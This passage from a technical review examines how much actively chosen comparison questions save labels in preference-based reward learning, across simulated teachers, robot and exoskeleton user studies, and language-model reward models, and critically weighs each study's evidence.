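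*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, measures progress by the average cosine of the angle between the plausible weights and the true ones. This average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when every plausible set of weights points in the right direction. After 200 questions, the posterior was close to the true weights. The method did significantly better than a version that didn't choose its questions actively, and better than one that picked them from a fixed set. The test statistics imply that its average advantage was 2.7 times the standard deviation of the paired differences against the first version and 0.8 times against the second. Each test used 2,000 pairs of measurements, but many probably came from the same run. If so, the pairs are not independent, and the tests overstate the significance.

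Constructing questions helped only because good pairs of drives are hard to find. When questions could use any difference in features, without the need to find two drives that produce it, a fixed set of questions worked as well as constructing them, though active selection still helped.

Constructing questions one at a time took up to 189 seconds per question in later simulations by Stanford ILIAD. Choosing ten at once is much faster, but the program can't use the first nine answers to choose the tenth question, so it learns less from each answer.

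### Ensemble disagreement in deep reinforcement learning

Christiano and colleagues used an oracle to test how much each part of their method contributed. Their program normally drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which three reward networks disagreed most. They compared this with choosing pairs at random, using 700 labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Random selection did better on some tasks.

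The disagreement score has been called a crude approximation. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes it as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of networks that predict a win for the first clip. With three networks, the score can only be 0 or 0.22, so it cannot rank the pairs on which the networks disagree. It also ignores how confident the networks are. If they give the first clip a 51, 51 and 49 percent chance of winning, the score is 0.22, the same as for chances of 95, 95 and 5 percent. The variance of the probabilities would be about 0.0001 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

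The timing of the questions also mattered. In a version of the program that asked them all at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Even a good rule for choosing questions can't prevent this if the clips available at the start don't include behaviour the agent learns later.

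### Simulated teachers with flaws

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref to test methods on less perfect simulated users, which they call teachers. The benchmark has two walking tasks, Walker and Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. They tested two learning algorithms: PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, and PEBBLE, which first explores without reward and later reuses old experience by relabelling it with the latest reward model. Both used an ensemble of three reward networks and chose questions by how much the networks disagreed. PEBBLE was given up to 2,000 labels for the walking tasks and up to 20,000 for the arm tasks.

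| Teacher | How it answers | Effect on learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more true reward | Fairly efficient |
| Equal | Calls a pair a tie if the rewards are close | Fairly efficient, and better than the oracle on hard tasks such as Quadruped |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips earn little | Fairly efficient, and better than the oracle on hard tasks such as Quadruped |
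| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10 percent of the time | Often poor |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model | Often poor |
| Myopic | Gives the end of each clip more weight | No separate conclusion |

The thresholds for ties and skips were 10 percent of the current agent's average total reward over a clip of the same length, so they rose as the agent improved. The myopic teacher multiplies the reward of each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65 percent of the weight.

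The stochastic teacher's answers follow the same likelihood that the algorithms use to fit their reward models. Poor results with this teacher therefore show that noise can reduce performance even when the assumed likelihood is correct.

The mistake teacher creates another problem, because it errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90 percent chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90 percent of the time, every pair should have a gap of 2.2. No reward function can satisfy this, because the gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two. Training on softened labels, which treat each answer as only 95 percent certain, barely helped when Lee and colleagues tested it on Walker with 500 labels.

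They also compared ways of choosing questions for PEBBLE on Quadruped. Choosing by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of a single network's prediction worked better than choosing at random. Choosing a varied set of clips did no better than random selection and took longer. With the teacher that reports ties, questions chosen by uncertainty led to more ties than questions chosen by the other rules, but still produced better agents. This teacher never errs, so a tie shows precisely that two rewards are close, whereas a person's "about equal" may be less precise.

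Quadruped is one task, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary between tasks. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents for several simulated teachers with conflicting preferences, reports only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. Agents trained on randomly chosen questions achieved most of the possible return, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more than which clips it showed.

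### PreferenceEKF and four other methods

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF, their Kalman filter for reward networks, with four other ways of representing uncertainty: an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and Monte Carlo sampling of the last layer. They used 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, covering simulated walking and running, a robot hand twirling a pen, and maze navigation. They started each method with 8 labelled comparisons and then added 60 more from a pool of 150,000, chosen either at random or by information gain.

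The simulated user's labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, which all the methods assume. The user picked the worse clip in roughly 5 to 15 percent of comparisons. Zhou and Biyik considered this error rate when setting the filter's noise, and found that the filter's performance was sensitive to all its noise settings. These settings would be harder to choose with a real person, whose error rate would be unknown.

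The main measure was the log-likelihood of 3,000 test comparisons, which is higher when a model assigns more probability to the observed choices. Zhou and Biyik summarised each run by the normalised area under its log-likelihood curve, which is higher when a model learns quickly and finishes with a good result. They repeated the experiment with 12 random seeds and used one-sided bootstrap tests.

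| Method | Gain from active over random questions | p | Lead of active PreferenceEKF over this method's active version | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | | |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.064 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 | < 0.001 |

Active querying clearly helped the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling. It didn't help dropout, and its small benefit for PreferenceEKF was not statistically significant. Active PreferenceEKF beat every other method except last-layer sampling, which performed about as well.

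The differences in the table also imply that PreferenceEKF with random questions beat the ensemble with active ones by about 0.04. In this experiment, changing how the model learned from its labels helped more than choosing the questions actively. PreferenceEKF had part of its lead before it chose any questions. After the first 8 labels, it often predicted the test choices much better than the other methods. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the other methods may have overfitted those labels.

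When Zhou and Biyik selected questions by ensemble-style disagreement or by the entropy of the forecast instead of by information gain, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling no longer did better with active questions than with random ones. Active PreferenceEKF did especially badly with disagreement on one pen dataset and one maze.

The size of the ensemble also affects the comparison. In a separate test with three seeds, the final log-likelihood was −0.52 for an ensemble of 5 networks and −0.31 for one of 100. PreferenceEKF scored −0.22 with 5 sampled networks and −0.26 with 100. Dropout scored −0.72 with 100 samples, slightly worse than the −0.69 that always forecasting 50–50 would score.

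PreferenceEKF was also the fastest method. Its active version took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for last-layer sampling. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training to match PreferenceEKF's time, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn, but last-layer sampling still performed well.

On one walking dataset with three seeds, PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was the second lowest, behind the active ensemble's. Across all 12 datasets, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling appeared the best calibrated.

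In an additional test on recordings of real robot arms, where a successful attempt counted as preferred to a failed one, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling again did best. In another, on three tasks with camera images, PreferenceEKF performed about as well as the ensemble, and the benefit of choosing questions actively varied by task.

### How far the label savings carry over

When the likelihood is correct and the model can represent the true reward, the model can learn faster from actively chosen questions than from random ones. But the benefit ranges from large to none, depending on the model, the selection rule and the task. Neither Sadigh's cosine nor Zhou and Biyik's area under the curve directly shows how many labels were saved.

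Better predictions may not lead to better behaviour. Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train agents on the recorded data, and all the active methods produced agents of similar quality, despite large differences in log-likelihood. These agents did about as well as ones trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. A method that predicts choices better would therefore not necessarily reduce the number of labels needed to train a good agent.

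Experiments with an oracle can also underestimate how many labels people would need to give. Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with human raters, although only once per task. On the simulated robots, human labels were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as the oracle's. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often matched about 3,300 oracle labels. But people did better than the oracle at training a four-legged robot, apparently because they were instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright, useful guidance that the task's own reward provided less well.

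Zhou and Biyik also repeated their comparison with crowdsourced human labels. None of the five methods predicted these labels well, and none did better with active questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had different preferences from one another, which a model of a single person cannot represent. Individual annotators may also not have followed the Bradley–Terry model, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

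B-Pref tests each flaw separately, and its mistake teacher errs equally often on every question it answers. Real people may make more mistakes when two clips are hard to tell apart, and an active program may ask about such clips more often than one that chooses clips at random. People may also repeat the same mistake whenever they see the same pair. Among B-Pref's teachers, only the myopic one does this, and all its mistakes come from giving more weight to the end of a clip. None of the teachers gets tired, so the benchmark can't show whether active querying would still save labels with people who do.

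## Experiments with people and robots

Real people, unlike simulated users, can report whether a question was hard to answer and whether they like the resulting behaviour. But each question takes up their time, especially when a robot has to perform both options, so experiments with robots tend to involve few people and few questions.

### Teaching a robot to play mini-golf

Bıyık and colleagues first tested their active Gaussian process method in simulations of a car and of a robot that tosses an object into a basket. The reward depended on four features for the car and two for the robot. The simulated user followed the probit model, and the true reward was either linear or quadratic in these features. The Gaussian process learned quadratic rewards better than a linear reward model did. The linear model learned linear rewards faster, but the Gaussian process caught up within 200 questions.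 Active questions also made learning considerably faster than random ones did.

The size of that last advantage depends on the test set. Random actions mostly produce dull behaviour, such as a car that creeps back and forth, so Bıyık and colleagues tested the models on behaviours that differed by at least a minimum amount. They note that dull behaviour would dominate a very large test set, and random questions could then seem as good as active ones or better. Active querying therefore helps most when the reward model has to be accurate for unusual as well as typical behaviour.

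In the user study, ten people aged 19 to 28 taught a real robot arm to play a version of mini-golf. Each person first gave eight targets different scores, from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or positions of the targets, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 50 comparisons in shuffled order: 15 for each of three methods, and 5 random ones to test the predictions. Finally, the robot played the best shot according to each method, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9. The table gives averages with standard errors.

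| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process, active questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear model, active questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The active Gaussian process did significantly better on both measures than the active linear model and the Gaussian process with random questions. Both active methods chose questions by information gain, so comparing them isolates the effect of the Gaussian process. The comparison with random questions isolates the effect of active querying, since both methods used a Gaussian process.

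The first comparison is harder to interpret than the second because each model was used to select its own questions. The linear model's questions covered only shots near the limits of speed and angle, so the two models also learned from different answers. Fitting both to the same answers would separate the effect of the model from that of the questions. The task also suited the Gaussian process. A linear reward is always highest near a corner of the robot's range, so a robot maximizing it can't aim at a target in the middle. This probably explains why the linear model's shots got much lower ratings than those of the Gaussian process with random questions, although the two methods predicted choices equally well.

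The accuracy scores come from only 50 test answers, five per person. The active Gaussian process predicted 37 of them correctly, and each alternative predicted 31. People answered using scores they had assigned in advance, which probably made them more consistent than they would be on a matter of taste. Each model also learned from one person, whereas Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced labels and saw no advantage from active questions.

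Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, report the same user study and add more simulations, including one of a swimming robot with ten features. In that simulation, when the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still performed worse than the linear model after 200 questions. They attribute this to the larger number of features.

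Bıyık and colleagues also tested a variant for finding the best behaviour instead of learning the whole reward function. One option in each question is the current favourite, so the program has to search only for the other. With 1,000 recorded behaviours to choose from, the variant took 0.12 seconds per question. The original method took over 80 seconds, so a person answering 15 questions would wait about 20 minutes in total. The variant was the quickest to find good behaviour in the driving and swimming simulations, although the original method eventually found better behaviour in the driving simulation. A version of Thompson sampling took only milliseconds per question, but performed worse than both methods in these two simulations. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that it tends to compare options with similar rewards, which makes the answers noisier.

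### Questions that people can answer

Volume removal can ask people to compare two options they can barely tell apart. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite, the robot might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

The experiments tested whether choosing questions by information gain avoids ones that are hard to answer. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 people answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task they answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each one. They rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

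People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart, while information gain avoided this problem, and the difference was significant in both simulations. At the end of each simulation, people saw the best behaviour according to each of the two learned rewards and significantly preferred the one based on information-gain questions. The researchers skipped this step on the real robot because finding the best movement would have taken too long.

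This study did not compare active querying with random questions, so it cannot show how many labels active querying saves. In the paper's tests with simulated users, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions. Information gain's questions may therefore have been easier in large part because they avoided volume removal's near-identical pairs. The participants had also ranked the features by importance before they began, which was meant to make their answers more consistent.

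### Tuning exoskeletons for comfort

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears to assist movement. Its settings affect comfort, which only the wearer can judge. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used comparisons to tune the step length of Atalante, a leg exoskeleton that walks without crutches. Their program fits Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process model with the Laplace approximation and chooses each new setting by Thompson sampling.

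Three able-bodied people each completed 20 walks, with step lengths chosen from 15 options between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each walk, the wearer compared it with the previous one, because people had difficulty remembering more than two walks. Wearers could also suggest a longer or shorter step, which the program recorded as a preference for the suggested length over the one they had just tried. The kernel gave neighbouring step lengths a correlation of 0.97. The noise setting implied that a wearer would pick the better of two very different step lengths about 91 percent of the time.

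After 20 walks, each wearer tried the step lengths with the highest, middling and lowest estimated reward, without knowing which was which. All three wearers ranked them in the order the model predicted. The chance of three random rankings all matching is 1 in 216, so the model had clearly learned something about each wearer's preferences. However, the test does not show that the step length with the highest estimate was the best of the 15, or that another method would have needed more walks. One wearer also tuned step length together with step duration, and then with step width, and the blind rankings were again consistent with the model.

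In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tuned many parameters at once by searching the space of settings along one line at a time. They found that people's preferences corresponded to objective measures of how dynamic a gait was, but also differed from person to person.

More recent studies have tuned the strength and timing of exoskeleton assistance. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) and *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used hip exoskeletons with six adjustable parameters. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) studied assistance for the ankle and elbow.

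| Study | Wearers | Parameters | Comparisons per wearer | Baseline | Did wearers prefer the result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tucker and colleagues (2019) | 3 able-bodied | 1, or 2 for one wearer | 19, plus suggestions | None | Yes, in blind rankings of three gaits |
| Ramella and colleagues | 8 healthy | 6 | 12 | None | Mostly, over altered versions of it |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 healthy | 6 | 20 at each of three speeds | Random settings | Yes, in 90.7% of choices |
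| Baek and colleagues | 9 healthy | 2 (ankle) or 3 (elbow) | 300 (ankle) or 125 (elbow) | Two other Gaussian process models | Not tested |

### How strong the comfort tests are

Ramella and colleagues used a linear reward and sampled its weights with the Metropolis algorithm. In each comparison, wearers walked for 20 seconds with one assistance profile, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another profile, so 12 comparisons took about nine minutes of walking. Later, wearers compared their final profile with altered versions of it, in random order. Most preferred the original, but four of the eight did not consistently prefer it when the researchers changed how quickly the assistance built up. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people notice this change less when the strength and timing of the peak suit them. They don't report whether wearers knew which profile was their own.

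The alterations changed peak strength by 2 newton-metres, out of an explored range of 3, and the timings by about 70 percent of their range. Preferring the original to such different profiles is weak evidence that it was close to the best. The linear reward is another limitation, because it favours one end of each feature's range. All eight wearers ended up with a profile in which the hip-extension assistance peaked almost as early as the device allowed, but the method would tend to produce this result even if people liked a moderately early peak best.

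One of the study's physical measurements supports the learned preferences. For every wearer, the profiles they chose wasted less power, on average, working against the wearer's movement than the profiles they rejected. The program did not use this measurement, so it is independent evidence that the wearers' answers were at least related to how well the assistance matched their walking.

Liu and colleagues used a Gaussian process and selected settings that scored high on predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. They drew most candidate settings from the region that currently looked best under the model. After the 20th comparison, the program began pairing the tuned setting with random ones without telling the wearer. The paper gives the number of these final comparisons as two in one place and five in another. Across all wearers and speeds, people chose the tuned setting 90.7 percent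 of the time. They chose it less often when the random setting produced a similar assistance profile.

The 90.7 percent does not show that the Gaussian process was necessary, because beating a random setting is easy even without a model. Suppose a program simply keeps the winner of each comparison and compares it with a new random setting. If the wearer never errs, after 20 comparisons the program has the best of 21 settings, which would beat another random one 21 times out of 22, or 95 percent of the time. Real wearers make mistakes, so this method would probably score below 95 percent.

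The physical benefits are similarly hard to attribute to the tuning. Walking on a treadmill with the tuned assistance took 14.5 to 15.4 percent less energy than walking with the device switched off, and 8.6 to 13.0 percent less than walking without it. The assistance helped, but an untuned standard profile might have helped too. The muscle measurements are more relevant because they compare tuned settings with random ones. In two wearers, the random settings led to 19 and 23 percent more muscle activation at the two speeds tested.

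None of these three studies measured how many comparisons a wearer needs, because the researchers fixed the number in advance. Liu and colleagues list earlier studies that tuned two parameters in 12 comparisons and four parameters in 50, but those studies used different devices and success criteria, so their numbers are hard to compare.

### Reusing answers at other speeds and loads

A person's favourite setting can change with walking speed or the weight they are lifting. Tuning each condition separately multiplies the number of questions. Baek and colleagues instead add the condition c to the kernel:

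k((x, c), (x′, c′)) = k(x, x′) · k(c, c′)

An answer about setting x in one condition then gives some information about similar settings in similar conditions. In their simulations with five conditions equally spaced along one dimension, the rewards of the same setting had a correlation of 0.88 between neighbouring conditions and 0.14 between the two most distant ones.

To test this on people, the researchers collected far more answers than a normal tuning session would. Six adults tried 101 ankle settings at each of three walking speeds. Six people, including three from the ankle group, tried 25 elbow settings in each of five combinations of load and prior exercise, and repeated the first setting at the end. The researchers checked how well a model given only a few of these trials could reproduce the reward estimated from all the trials in the same condition.

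With five trials per condition, the shared model's estimates had an average correlation with the full-data estimates of 0.72 for the ankle and 0.53 for the elbow, compared with 0.64 and 0.48 for separate models. Separate models needed about 7.9 ankle trials and 6.0 elbow trials per condition to match the shared model, so sharing reduced the number of trials by about 37 percent for the ankle and 17 percent for the elbow. Each person would therefore need 15 trials instead of about 24 across the three walking speeds, or 25 instead of about 30 across the five elbow conditions.

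The saving depends on how similar the conditions are. In simulations where preferences in different conditions were unrelated, sharing answers between conditions gave worse estimates than learning each condition separately. In the elbow study, the separate models also came closer than the shared model to the full-data estimates once there were 16 or more trials per condition. This may be partly because Baek and colleagues also used separate models to produce the full-data estimates.

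Predicting answers left out of the training data is a more independent test. The shared model predicted these answers better than the separate models at every number of trials, but its predictions were still poor with five trials per condition. Wearers could prefer either setting or call a tie, so giving each reply an equal chance would assign the actual reply a probability of 33 percent. The shared model assigned it a geometric mean probability of 44 percent for the ankle and 37 percent for the elbow.

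These figures also come from data with some contradictions removed. Wearers rated each setting and compared it with the previous one. If they preferred the setting they had rated lower, they repeated their latest rating and the comparison until the two agreed, and the analysis used only the final answers. The order of the settings did not depend on the wearer's answers, so the study does not show whether sharing would shorten a live tuning session. Baek and colleagues cite earlier work that personalises hearing aids by sharing information between related preference-learning problems.

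### Fatigue and changing preferences

Most of these experiments were designed to keep fatigue low. Ramella and colleagues used a pilot study to choose walks short enough that people would neither tire nor forget the first option. Liu and colleagues gave wearers a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day's testing under two hours. The wearers were healthy and 25 years old on average. Older people and patients in rehabilitation, who could benefit more from such devices, may tire sooner and be able to answer fewer questions.

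To limit the burden, *Asking Easy Questions* assigns each question a cost in bits and stops when no available question has an information gain greater than its cost. The paper proves that this stopping rule is optimal, because the expected gain from any later series of questions cannot exceed their total cost. This assumes that the person's reward function is fixed and that someone can sensibly decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the person's time. The paper tested the rule only on simulated users.

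Baek and colleagues' elbow study gives some evidence that fatigue or experience can change people's preferences. In some conditions, people did 15 or 30 unassisted curls before trying the settings. After the curls, they tended to prefer stronger assistance that began earlier in the lift. However, the conditions without prior exercise always came first, so growing familiarity with the device could also explain the change. In the ankle study, the researchers suspect that strong assistance at the wrong moment may have made some people less willing to accept strong assistance later.

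A model with one fixed reward function can't represent such a change. If a wearer prefers weak assistance in the first ten comparisons and strong assistance in the next ten, the posterior is the same as for someone who alternates between the two throughout. In both cases the posterior indicates near indifference, although the first wearer may now clearly prefer strong assistance. Baek and colleagues propose giving older answers less weight but did not test this.

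## Language models: does modelling uncertainty save labels?

Comparing two pieces of text takes much longer than comparing two short video clips. Gleave and Irving (2022) calculate in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that, at five minutes per comparison, 100,000 labels would take one person over four years of full-time work. Active querying could reduce this work, but the reported savings for language models vary widely. Some studies find that it needs as many labels as random selection, while others report that it needs a tenth as many as standard training.

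### Choosing from a fixed pool of human labels

Gleave and Irving used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that people had already compared. Their program revealed only 4,096 of the labels. To choose each label, it drew 16 pairs at random and picked the pair that seemed most informative. The reward model was an ensemble of copies of a language model with 417 million parameters. Each copy started with its own random last layer and trained on its own random half of the revealed labels.

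They tried three selection rules: the forecast closest to 50–50, the highest choice variance, and a form of Thompson sampling. None led to significantly better predictions of people's choices than random selection.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then used it to label data for new ensembles, treating its probabilities as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the problem was its estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspect that copies of one pretrained model remain too similar after fine-tuning to disagree where they should.

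In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found a second problem in the same Reddit data: many pairs concerned the same post. They used an ensemble of small networks on a frozen model with 7 billion parameters, and choosing pairs by information gain alone again did no better than random selection. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts. The program chose a whole batch before seeing any answers, and only about 70 percent of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

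Their remedy rewards variety as well as information:

score = information gain + β · [ log D − digamma(n + 1)/d ]

D is large if the pool contains few similar prompts, n is the number of similar prompts already chosen, and d is the dimension of the prompt's embedding. The digamma function grows roughly as a logarithm. Each time the program adds a prompt to the batch, n rises for similar prompts and their scores fall.

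With this score, the reward model needed 33 percent fewer human labels to predict choices as well as it did with random selection. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data, it needed 68 percent fewer. The saving on the Reddit data was about the same for models ten and twenty times larger than the 7-billion-parameter model.

Both parts of the score contributed, but the variety term doesn't use the reward model, so some of the saving comes from avoiding near-duplicates and not from modelling the reward model's uncertainty. Melo and colleagues tested only their reward models' predictions and did not use the models to train a language model.

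### Choosing among new responses

A program that writes its own responses has more pairs to choose from. Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each prompt, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and Gemini Nano stayed fixed throughout. To measure progress, they used the learned reward to pick the best of 100 responses, and the larger reward model compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

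The baseline, passive exploration, collects labels on pairs of ordinary responses. Thompson sampling matched its performance at 30,000 labels with about a tenth as many.

Some of this advantage could come from comparing better responses, because the final test depends on ranking the best few of 100, and two ordinary responses seldom include any of them. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore also tested Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses with high predicted rewards but uses a single estimate of the reward function. It did much worse than Thompson sampling, which is good evidence that the uncertainty estimates helped.

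In one example, the reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration ranked two responses in the wrong order and did not correct the mistake. The ensemble was also wrong at times, but its uncertainty interval still included the correct order, and it eventually ranked them correctly.

Choosing the pair with the highest choice variance worked very well at first but later fell far behind Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this rule keeps gathering information about responses already known to be poor.

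### A tenfold gain over offline training

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the language model as well as the reward model. They compared four ways of training a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Updates to the language model | Pair that receives a label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | After collecting all the labels | Two responses from the initial model |
| Periodic | Retraining from the start every 25,600 labels | Two responses from the latest version |
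| Online | After every 64 labels | A random two of 16 responses from the current model |
| Uncertainty-guided | After every 64 labels | Of the same 16, the pair whose predicted choice varies most |

The uncertainty-guided method measures this variation across its ensemble of 100 reward functions. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so a label for it would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

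The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, which sampled each label according to the Bradley–Terry model. The 200,000 training prompts covered tasks such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarisation. The evaluation used the same reward model to compute the probability that the trained model's response would be preferred to the initial model's on 1,000 new prompts.

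With fewer than 20,000 labels, the uncertainty-guided method matched offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million labels it would match offline training with a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. To make this projection, they fitted the following curve to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants for each method. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment. It also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, although training only on responses from the initial model may stop improving well before that.

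Ratios of labels can also make modest differences in quality look large. Suppose offline training has a win rate of 70 percent and b is 0.1. Ten times as many labels would raise that only to 76 percent, so a method that reached 76 percent with the original number of labels would count as ten times as efficient.

### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The tenfold figure compares the uncertainty-guided method with offline training, but the two differ in more than how they choose questions. Online methods get labels for the current model's responses, so the labels stay relevant as the model improves. They also make more use of the reward model, training the language model on 512 ordered pairs of responses for every 64 labels. The reward model ranks most of these pairs without a new label.

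Another difference is the "affirmative nudge", a small positive number ε in the training signal. For each pair, the program adjusts the probability of the first response in proportion to

p − ½ + ε

where p is the predicted probability that it beats the second. If p is 0.8, the signals for the two responses are 0.3 and −0.3 before the nudge, so they add up to zero. With the nudge they add up to 2ε, which slightly favours the responses the model has just produced. Without it, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

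Like the uncertainty-guided method, online training without uncertainty uses the frequent updates, the extra training pairs and the nudge, and generates 16 responses per prompt. The main difference is that it chooses its pair of responses at random. The uncertainty-guided method also has a larger network on top of the language model, but Asghari and colleagues found that this network did not improve the other methods.

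Online training did much better than offline training, and the uncertainty-guided method did better still. Modelling uncertainty therefore helped, but it accounts for only part of the tenfold saving in labels. The paper plots each method's win rate but gives the label saving only for all the changes combined. If online training had needed 50,000 labels to match the other two results, for example, uncertainty would have contributed a 2.5-fold saving and the other changes a fourfold one.

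### Online training where random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also compared active and random selection in online training, but with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It tested four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Several reward models and members of the GPT-5 family served as judges, labelling the pairs and measuring the final win rate.

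Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and language model, and active selection in the other 10. Many differences were small compared with the variation between the three runs of each experiment. Random selection was ahead in all six combinations judged by GPT-5 models. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.7 percent of the time after random selection and 49.0 percent after active selection.

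Active selection sometimes made training more stable. When a small Gemma model trained on harmlessness with a safety-focused judge, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random selection but did not fall with active selection. But in one of the instruction-following experiments, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

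We can learn little from these results about posteriors over rewards, because the selection rule did not use one. It first chose the prompts for which the language model's responses were least predictable, as measured by entropy. A request for a poem can have high entropy even if the reward model can predict exactly what kind of poem the person likes. The rule then chose the pairs of responses with the largest gap in estimated reward. The reward model predicts the person's choice most confidently for these pairs, so a rule that maximises information gain would seldom choose them.

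Active selection also took 20.2 times as long per cycle of labelling and training (181 seconds instead of 9). This delay is serious when another model can label the pairs almost instantly, but it would matter much less with human labels, since a few dozen comparisons at five minutes each take several hours. Other selection rules may add less time, because small extra networks on a shared language model need little computation.

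### Informative pairs and useful training pairs

The question that most improves a reward model may produce a poor training example for a language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this with responses from 30 language models of different sizes. An ensemble estimated the rewards and their uncertainty, each selection rule chose two responses to each prompt, and a large language model judged them. Melikidze and colleagues then used each rule's dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model by DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model.

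The table shows the improvement over the initial model. The middle column gives the average improvement across tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general response quality. The last column gives the improvement on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: widest uncertainty about the choice | 0.016 | 0.297 |
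| Double Thompson sampling: best response under each of two draws | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB: cautious estimate of the best response and its strongest rival | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS: best response under one draw, worst under another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen: a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for fine-tuning and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, the three established bandit rules did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. For reward models, two of them also did worse, and the third, InfoMax, did about as well as random selection. The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did much better than random on both. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs they chose gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs. The reward model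 improved more gradually and needed about 40,000.

Their explanation is that DPO learns best from a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are good at finding strong responses, so they often compare two strong ones. These comparisons help identify the best response but give the language model a weak and noisy training signal.

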